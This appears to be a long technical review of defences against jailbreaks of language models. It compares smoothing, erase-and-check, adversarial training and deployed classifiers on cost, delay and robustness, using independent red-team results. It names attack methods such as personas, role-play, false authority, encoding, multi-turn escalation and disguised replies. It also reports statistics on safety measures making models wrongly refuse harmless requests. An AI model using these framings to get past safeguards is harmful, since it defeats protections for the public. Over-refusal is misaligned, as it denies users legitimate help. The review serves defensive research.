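Pratap and colleagues left out safety training and filters on the model's replies because they wanted to trace each failure to a wrapper's own assumption. Their results do not apply to those methods. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, a guard model that classifies both prompts and replies cut the fluent search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The guard helped much less against a language model that rewrote the requests, reducing its success rate from 22% to 19%. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against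 Jailbreaks*, found no single best defence among 15, but found that well-chosen combinations of input and output defences gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness.

### Choosing a model or choosing a wrapper

In the single-turn test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of wrapper. Undefended models gave harmful replies to between 0% and 56% of the prompts. The largest gap between the best and worst wrapper on a single model was 34.5 points, on Granite. Even with its best wrapper, Granite gave harmful replies to 28% of the prompts, while four undefended models gave none.

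This advice depends on the kind of attack. Luo and Han tested three well-known persona prompts with up to five attempts per request. On Vicuna, these succeeded for 95% to 100% of requests, compared with 58% for plain requests. On GPT-4o, they never succeeded, although plain requests succeeded 7% of the time. They think that newer models have learned to recognise fixed personas, which may also explain why four models in the audit resisted every prompt. Recognising personas does not make these models safe against other framings. On GPT-4o, prompts that disguise the request as a different task succeeded for up to 98% of requests, with 36 attempts each.

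The audit's multi-turn test supports the same conclusion. When harmful intent was spread over four turns with the monitor running, an average of 42.10% of conversations ended in a jailbreak. The rate was 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1 and 5.0% on OLMo 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 had been one of the safest models in the study but was the least safe in this test.

Some of this resistance may come from over-refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that, with no added defence, Llama 2 refused half of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 8% for Vicuna. Pratap and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless prompts, so the four resistant models might also over-refuse.

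## One chat reply under each defence: delay, computing and wrong refusals

Most messages to a chat model are harmless, so most of the delay and computing that a defence adds comes from handling honest users' messages. For example, a user might ask a harmless question of 100 tokens, about 75 words, and get an answer of 300 tokens. Without a defence, the chat window shows each word as the model produces it, so the user can start reading almost immediately.

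The table shows how many tokens the chat model processes under each defence, assuming a reworded question is about as long as the original.

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | None |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 1,000 | 3,000 | Judging ten answers |
| SemanticSmooth, ten copies | 2,000 | 4,000 | Judging ten answers |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, ten copies | 2,100 | 4,300 | Judging ten answers |
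| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 100 | 300 | 21 filter checks |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 300 | None |

The rewording defences need more computing than SmoothLLM because the model must write each new version of the question before answering it. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing also answers the original question if the vote goes in the user's favour.

### Ten answers in parallel

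Processing ten copies of a prompt takes ten times the computing, but the user doesn't necessarily wait ten times as long. The hardware has to load all the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and it can use one load for several copies at once. When Robey and colleagues timed SmoothLLM on Vicuna with random insertions, a prompt took 3.54 seconds with two copies and 4.16 seconds, or 18% longer, with ten.

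Lin and colleagues got a very different result for disrupt-and-rectify smoothing. A reply took 0.7 seconds without the defence, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. Time rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, as it would if the copies ran one after another. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method adds no significant computational overhead, which is hard to reconcile with replies taking eleven times as long with ten copies.

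*SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that SmoothLLM with ten copies of the prompt added 2,000 milliseconds of delay when the copies ran in sequence and 500 milliseconds when they ran in a batch.

Batching helps the user more than the operator. A busy service already fills its batches with different people's requests, so nine extra copies of one question take places that other requests could have filled. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares the delay and energy use of several defences and finds that both rise in proportion to the number of tokens generated. SmoothLLM was one of the two most resource-intensive defences.

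### Why the user sees a blank screen

Because SmoothLLM votes on complete answers, it can't show the first words of any answer before the vote, which might go against that answer.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second. The 300-token answer takes six seconds, and an undefended model would show it as it was written. With SmoothLLM, the user sees nothing until all ten answers are finished and judged, even if the copies run in parallel. If they run in sequence, the wait is about a minute. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing can display its final answer word by word, but the model starts writing that answer only after the vote.

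### How few copies can support a vote

Using fewer copies is the obvious way to save computing, but a small vote says little about how the model would respond to other altered copies. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly altered copy gets a safe answer. All $N$ copies get safe answers with probability $p^N$. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound on $p$ after a unanimous vote is the value at which $p^N = 0.025$:

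$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/N}.$$

| Copies, all with safe answers | Lower bound on $p$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

Pratap and colleagues point out that the bound passes one half only with six or more copies. This is because, if safe and harmful answers were equally likely, five safe answers in a row would happen one time in 32 (3.1%), which is too often to rule out equal odds. Six in a row would happen one time in 64 (1.6%).

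A unanimous vote needs at least six copies. If one copy disagrees, the defender needs nine. A one-sided 95% bound is less strict and needs only five unanimous copies.

Even a vote that passes this test shows only that most altered copies of this prompt would get the same verdict, and the judge could still be wrong about all of them. A two-copy vote can be useful without such a bound, as it was against GCG, but the evidence comes from average results over many attacks and gives little assurance about any single prompt.

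### Answers to misspelt questions

The user may also get a worse answer, because SmoothLLM returns the model's reply to a copy with typos in it. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science. The table shows accuracy when SmoothLLM overwrites a run of characters equal to 5% of the prompt:

| Model and test | Accuracy from guessing | No defence | 2 copies | 20 copies |
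|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PIQA | 50% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
| Vicuna, PIQA | 50% | 77.4% | 60.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2, OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.8% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna, OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.1% | 25.8% | 25.8% |

With 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA fell by about six points, which is between a fifth and a quarter of the models' advantage over guessing. Swapping scattered characters lowered accuracy more than overwriting a single run of them, leaving Llama 2 at 64.3% and Vicuna at 66.1%. Using only two copies took less computing but lowered accuracy further.

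Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on OpenBookQA as particularly close, but each question has four options, so both models had fallen to about the level of guessing. They say the same of a third test, ToxiGen, where the undefended models scored only 52% to 53% on a two-way choice, so their scores had little room to fall.

Chat questions have no answer options to vote on. SmoothLLM picks one of the majority's answers at random, so extra copies of the prompt probably wouldn't make up for the loss in answer quality as they did on PIQA.

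Lin and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave the models 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. The table shows the share of replies that met the requirements:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
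| Erase-and-check | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 35.4% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, learned choice | 36.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved accuracy on the three open models and cut it by 30% on GPT-3.5. Rewording did much less harm, presumably because the model received readable text. *Attention Slipping* (2025) also reports a large loss of answer quality, too great for practical use, when SmoothLLM is tuned to protect as well as the paper's own defence. Both comparisons come from teams with a rival method, but Robey and colleagues' own results point in the same direction.

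In Robey and colleagues' variant, the model answers the unaltered prompt after the vote. This avoided the loss on a test of instruction-following, but it requires an eleventh answer and risks returning the model's reply to an intact jailbreak.

### From 21 filter checks to 166,751

Erase-and-check doesn't change the user's question, so an accepted question should get the same answer as it would without the defence. The extra computing comes from the filter checks. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter checks the whole question and 20 shortened versions, or 21 texts. It can stop checking a harmful prompt as soon as it flags one version, but a harmless prompt has to pass all 21 checks.

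The count rises quickly if the added text could be elsewhere. A block of $j$ tokens can start at $101-j$ places in a 100-token question, which gives 1,810 possible blocks of up to 20 tokens. For up to three tokens scattered anywhere, the number of checks is

$$1 + 100 + \binom{100}{2} + \binom{100}{3} = 1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751.$$

| What the attacker may have added to reach 100 tokens | Filter checks |
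|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,751 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each, anywhere | About 1.3 million |

The computing needed for each check depends on the filter. The 21 texts contain 1,890 tokens. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, roughly 1% as many as a seven-billion-parameter chat model, so reading all 21 texts takes about as much computing as the chat model would need for 18 extra tokens, which is under 5% of the computing for the whole reply. A seven-billion-parameter filter has to read almost five times as many tokens as the undefended chat model processes, plus its own instructions with every check.

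Kumar and colleagues found that DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 at checking for suffixes and up to 40 times faster at checking for inserted blocks. With DistilBERT, checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 4.59 seconds for up to four tokens and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

These times come from short prompts. Raising the maximum block length from 20 to 30 tokens added no time, probably because most prompts were too short to contain blocks of more than 20 tokens. Checking the 100-token question with every possible set of three scattered tokens deleted would take almost three minutes, even at one millisecond per check.

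Batching reduces the delay here too. In the *SecurityLingua* tests, erase-and-check with 20 versions of each prompt added 4,200 milliseconds when run in sequence and 880 milliseconds when run in a batch. For suffixes, a filter that reads from left to right could also reuse most of its work from one text to the next, because all 21 texts are beginnings of the same question. DistilBERT can't do this, because it uses the words on both sides to interpret each word.

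After the checks, the answer can appear word by word as usual. The chat model could also start writing during the checks and hold back its text until they finish, which would hide most of the delay when the filter is fast.

An operator who doesn't need the certificate can skip checks. Kumar and colleagues tested two shortcuts against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

- Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds.
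- Deleting one token at a time, always the one whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful to the filter, caught more than 94% after nine rounds. This took less than 0.06 seconds per prompt.

The second shortcut works wherever the attacker put the tokens, but it can take a lot of computing. Nine rounds on a 100-token question require 864 checks of shortened texts, compared with the 20 needed for certified protection against suffixes.

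A single check by a small detector gives a sense of the minimum delay. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a detector for models that take pictures and text. It added 0.13 seconds (17.6%) to the reply time of the smallest model tested and 0.27 seconds (9.4%) to that of the largest. The paper attributes the lower percentage to a nearly constant detector overhead, but the added time roughly doubled.

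### More checks, more false alarms

If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless questions and 1,811 checks would reject 84%. Real errors are not independent, because the shortened versions resemble one another.

Training on shortened versions of harmless prompts also helps limit wrong refusals. After Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT this way, it still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when checking for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy faster as the number of checks grew.

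Lin and colleagues report much worse results for erase-and-check, whose score on harmless instructions fell by about half on Vicuna and Llama 2. Since the method only accepts or rejects prompts, their filter must have rejected about half of the instructions that the models would otherwise have followed, unless their version also altered the prompts. They attribute the drop to the lack of a step to restore the text after disrupting it, but the published method never passes disrupted text to the chat model.

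A filter may well raise more false alarms on long instructions with unusual requirements than on the short, simple requests that Kumar and colleagues used. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on messages like those its own users send.

### Refusals after adversarial training

An adversarially trained model answers the 100-token question as fast as the original model, because the extra computing happened during training. However, it is more likely to wrongly refuse the user's request.

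Hu and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They also used MMLU to check general knowledge. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model answered and its accuracy on MMLU:

| Training | Llama 3, XSTest | Llama 3, MMLU | Qwen2.5, XSTest | Qwen2.5, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
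| None added | 66.0% | 63.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

On Llama 3, DAT reduced the model's compliance with harmless prompts from 0.660 to 0.464, or from 165 prompts to 116, while its MMLU score barely changed. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this drop, because MMLU questions rarely sound dangerous and so don't test how the model handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

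An ordinary user would notice the difference less often than XSTest scores suggest. If 1% of a service's harmless messages resemble XSTest prompts, a drop of 19.6 points means about two extra wrong refusals per thousand harmless messages. Those refusals would mostly affect people whose work or circumstances involve dangerous-sounding subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

Circuit breakers don't seem to increase wrong refusals on XSTest. Llama 3 answered 67.2% of the harmless prompts with them and 66.0% without. But the developers included XSTest in the training data, so Hu and colleagues discount the result.

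*OR-Bench*, a collection of 80,000 automatically generated prompts designed to provoke over-refusal, gave the opposite result. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post about the publicly released models, reports that circuit breakers raised refusals on these prompts from 4% to 38.5%. On 200 ordinary user messages, refusals rose only from 5.5% to 9%. Circuit breakers therefore cause over-refusal, but mainly on requests that contain suspicious words or topics.

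### Which costs engineering can reduce

Some of the computing used for smoothing is avoidable. With ten copies, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if at least six answers are harmful, so once five are safe, the remaining copies can't change the result. The operator could therefore run five copies of every prompt and add more only when the answers disagree. For a typical harmless question, this would halve the computing without changing the outcome, though the 95% bound needs six safe answers.

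The defence that adds noise to embeddings saves more by voting on only the first 20 tokens of the reply. If the model then continues with a single copy, it generates 480 tokens for the 300-token answer instead of 3,000, and the user can start reading almost at once.

Other drawbacks are inherent to the methods. Smoothing always needs several altered copies of the prompt, and altering the text enough to break an attack can also damage an honest question. Erase-and-check keeps its certificate only if the filter checks every permitted deletion, because an attacker could use a suffix of a length the operator skipped. Faster hardware can make the time for 21 checks negligible, but it helps much less when the number of checks grows with the cube of the question's length.

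It is less clear how much over-refusal adversarial training has to cause. Developers can include in the training data harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the circuit-breaker results suggest that the benefit may not extend far beyond those prompts. They can also train less aggressively, but when Hu and colleagues adjusted DAT until compliance was close to the original model's, it resisted generated prompts about as poorly as earlier adversarial training methods had.

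## Deployed safeguards in 2026: classifiers and independent tests

A company that runs its own chat model can add classifiers that detect only a few kinds of dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic has described its version, Constitutional Classifiers, in two detailed papers. OpenAI uses classifiers in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, examines the conversations that the first flags. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing further classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals and can interrupt a reply.

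### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about which content to allow and which to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. They turn the rules into training examples in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, with harmful and harmless replies.
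2. The researchers vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known kinds of jailbreak, sometimes several at once.
3. The model without safety training reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns.

They then fine-tune two language models on the examples, one as an input classifier and one as an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the chat model writes it, and after each token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. The user can start reading before the reply is complete, which SmoothLLM does not allow.

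This is still adversarial training, where the perturbation set is the translations, paraphrases and generated attacks. Unlike R2D2 or CAT, it generates attacks from written descriptions instead of searching with the model's gradients, and the model it trains only has to classify text.

A classifier only has to judge whether a message is harmful, which avoids a difficulty that Jain and colleagues had with chat models, where the correct reply to an altered prompt was often unclear. Translating a request for a nerve agent into French, for example, doesn't make it harmless. A classifier also can't make the chat model worse at conversation, although it can block harmless messages. Checking the output is especially helpful against fluent jailbreaks, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous details whatever story the attacker told to get it. The check can still miss details that the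 model disguises.

The training generalised to some unfamiliar attacks, although the results do not certify robustness. Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on chemical-weapons requests, using jailbreak techniques and text transformations kept out of the training data. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Robustness generally rose with more transformations in training, more training data and larger classifiers.

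### Human attackers and the first version

For the main human test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if it gave at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

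Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Even these nine may overstate the danger, because the most successful participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long replies that scored points for their length.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built the more practical chemical-weapons version that they used in the automated test. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The human red-teamers never attacked that version, so the strongest evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

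### The cheaper version

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering fragments of it through a harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its reply, which the output classifier could not always interpret without the prompt. These tricks made the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

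The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues then added a preliminary check that uses little compute, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious conversations.

In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's activations. The model already computes these activations when it writes its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

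Training a probe to monitor a reply in progress has one complication. A harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, but the training label covers the whole reply. Let $\bar z_t$ be the probe's average score over the 16 tokens up to position $t$, with higher scores meaning more harmful. Let $\ell_t$ be the ordinary classification loss at that position. Training minimises

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

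The weights are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. A harmless opening gets little weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with little penalty even when the reply later becomes dangerous. In a harmless reply, a false alarm with a high score gets a large weight and so a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop the reply.

In December 2025 tests, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the separate classifier, and the system combined their scores. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

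| Design | Computing, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computing, not the chat model's. If the older pair added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds roughly 1%. This is far less than SmoothLLM, which multiplies the computing by ten.

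The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% rate for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They contrast the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in the last about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each received. The programmes also used different questions and payments. However, testers attacked the last design for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight questions at half the detail.

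Test results depend heavily on who does the attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The refusal rate also depends on where a company sets the threshold. In a July 2026 post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that the model's cybersecurity classifiers have a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models. Anthropic deliberately set them to block a large share of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Like over-refusal from adversarial training, this mainly affects people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

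### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic organised the tests above on its own systems. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same set of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a fixed technique that gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain. The tests used 72 requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

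The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums. Many are semantic, such as role-play, false authority and requests to complete a fictional document, while others encode or translate the request. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half.

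| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain when tested on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were when tested on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grading errors can't explain a gap this large. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed. In a check against 600 human labels, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher.

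The weaknesses also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the dollar figures measure

Developers want to know how much effort an attacker needs, and the cost of finding a working attack is a closer measure of this than a success rate. That cost is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test a technique and the number of techniques an attacker has to try.

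The headline figures for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and gains little from near-copies of it. Excluding biology, the estimated cost for this attacker is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

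The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be

$$(1-p)^{1000},$$

which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. So a search that finds nothing is compatible with up to three combinations in a thousand working. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Timm and colleagues give the same limit wherever random search found nothing, even for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the matching figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that the two are equally strong.

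All the dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the labour of building it. The test also excluded adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues note can be particularly effective against the most robust models but are too expensive to run at this scale. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers consistently find ways around frontier developers' safeguards.

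In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure. An attempt counts as a success if it produces one harmful answer, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

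### Cisco's multi-turn results

The results look much worse for every developer in a May 2026 study by the network company Cisco. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the researchers tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. In the conversations, the attacker could adapt over several turns by adopting a persona, reframing or splitting up a refused request, or escalating gradually.

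About 18% of single prompts and 73% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits for single prompts to nearly 25% for multi-turn attacks, and the rate against Anthropic's Claude models rose from similarly low levels to between 11% and 16%. The highest multi-turn rate was 88%, against a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest, about 8%, despite a fairly high single-prompt rate, so ranking the models by single-prompt results would have been misleading.

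These results are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco tested earlier models, and its requests covered a much wider range of content. Single-prompt attacks succeeded most often when they requested hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks, and a classifier trained to detect chemical-weapons instructions would not be expected to block profanity.

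Cisco's attackers could also respond to what the model said, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up message.

Finally, the two studies count different things. Suppose every technique works on 20% of requests to some model. Cisco would report a 20% attack success rate, while FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks, because no technique reaches its 75% threshold. An attacker has a good chance of getting one offensive paragraph from such a model, but would have a much harder time getting reliable answers to dozens of connected technical questions.

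### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Added capability and its breadth are used to measure severity, and ease of use and ease of discovery are used to measure likelihood.

A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Added capability matters most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools poses little extra danger, however easy it is to find.

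The baseline for that score moves as tools improve. Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July and gave the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for added capability, since every scanner detects the flaw.

FAR.AI's cost estimates are relevant to how easily a jailbreak can be found, but not to how much capability it gives an attacker. Its graders checked whether answers were specific, relevant and usable, not whether they were correct or would help an attacker do something new. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scores before then.

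### Which layer stopped the attack

Outside testers of a closed system see only its final response. When Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol blocks an attack, the reason could be the model's own safety training, a check on the prompt, a probe inside the model or a check on the reply. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This explanation is plausible given what the companies have published, but the experiment did not test it.

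Users can occasionally switch one component on or off. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its multi-turn rate by more than 40 points. Users cannot switch classifiers on or off, so usually only the developer can measure each layer separately.

Sharma and colleagues did this for their 2025 prototype. They took a random tenth of the prompts from the human test and ran them with different layers in place:

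| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because participants often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers, so even a model without safeguards gave few answers that counted as harmful. Safety training blocked only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers blocked nearly all the rest.

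Those proportions apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may be quite different for newer models. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside the classifiers. If a company had also trained its chat model adversarially, FAR.AI's results could not show how much that training contributed.

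## What the cases share: no boundary around language

The table compares the sets of inputs that the defences protect against and shows whether the evidence for each defence is a proof or a test.

| Defence | Inputs it covers | Proved or measured | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images | Small changes to every colour value | Measured | Rotation, warping, a different picture |
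| Gaussian smoothing on images | Changes shorter than the certified radius | Proved | Longer changes |
| SmoothLLM | Attacks that a few typos break | Proved if the attack is fragile enough | Stories and personas that survive typos |
| Rewording defences | Attacks that lose their framing in a summary or paraphrase | Measured | Framing that survives rewording |
| Erase-and-check | A limited number of tokens added to a request that the filter recognises | Proved | Longer additions, rewritten requests |
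| Random masking or replacement, with a detector | About two changed tokens, or a suffix of about six | Proved, but with very weak guaranteed detection | Most paraphrases |
| Training on GCG strings (R2D2) | Strings that the search can produce | Measured | Past-tense requests, many PAIR prompts |
| Training on altered embeddings or activations | Small internal changes, plus whatever the model generalises to | Measured | Many generated prompts and human conversations |
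| Distributional adversarial training | Prompts like those a diffusion model writes | Measured, with a theorem about the average | Kinds of prompt that the diffusion model rarely writes |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Known and generated kinds of attack on listed topics | Measured | Other topics, some disguised replies |

For text, the proofs that don't assume fragility cover only changes that can be counted, such as added or replaced tokens. The evidence that any defence works against fluent jailbreaks comes from tests.

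### Why a neighbourhood suits pictures better than prompts

A robust image classifier $f$ has to satisfy

$$f(x+\delta)=y \qquad \text{for every } \delta\in S,$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label and $S$ is the perturbation set. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so $S$ contains only changes small enough to keep the label correct.

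The requirement for a chat model $M$ is different. Let $H$ be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The developer wants

$$H(x, M(x))=0 \qquad \text{for every text } x.$$

An attacker writing a natural-language jailbreak does not have to stay close to an original input. A prompt that shares no words with any known harmful request is still a jailbreak if it gets a harmful reply, so the perturbation set is all text.

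A defender might try to limit this set to texts that resemble known harmful requests, but close paraphrases can be far apart when distance is measured in edits, as the two Halloween requests are.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) defines the set by meaning instead. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the instruction or imaginary setting around it. The attacker can change the query freely but has to keep the concept. The paper assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects how probable each one is. A plain request and a role-play version can then belong to the same set even if they share few tokens.

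This describes fluent jailbreaks much better than an edit count, but a defender cannot easily certify such a set, because nobody can list all the queries and there is no agreed distance between them. The defender also has to identify a prompt's concept to decide whether the prompt belongs to the set, and a jailbreak may hide that concept. The division between query and concept is also partly a matter of definition, since Su and colleagues treat part of a new query as belonging to the concept if the query changes which answers are possible.

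### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They warn that another decade of research may not produce meaningful progress.

Jailbreaks would be hard to define even with a formal test for harm. If an attacker writes a harmful text and asks a model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attacker has learned nothing. Researchers have no common standard for whether this counts as a jailbreak.

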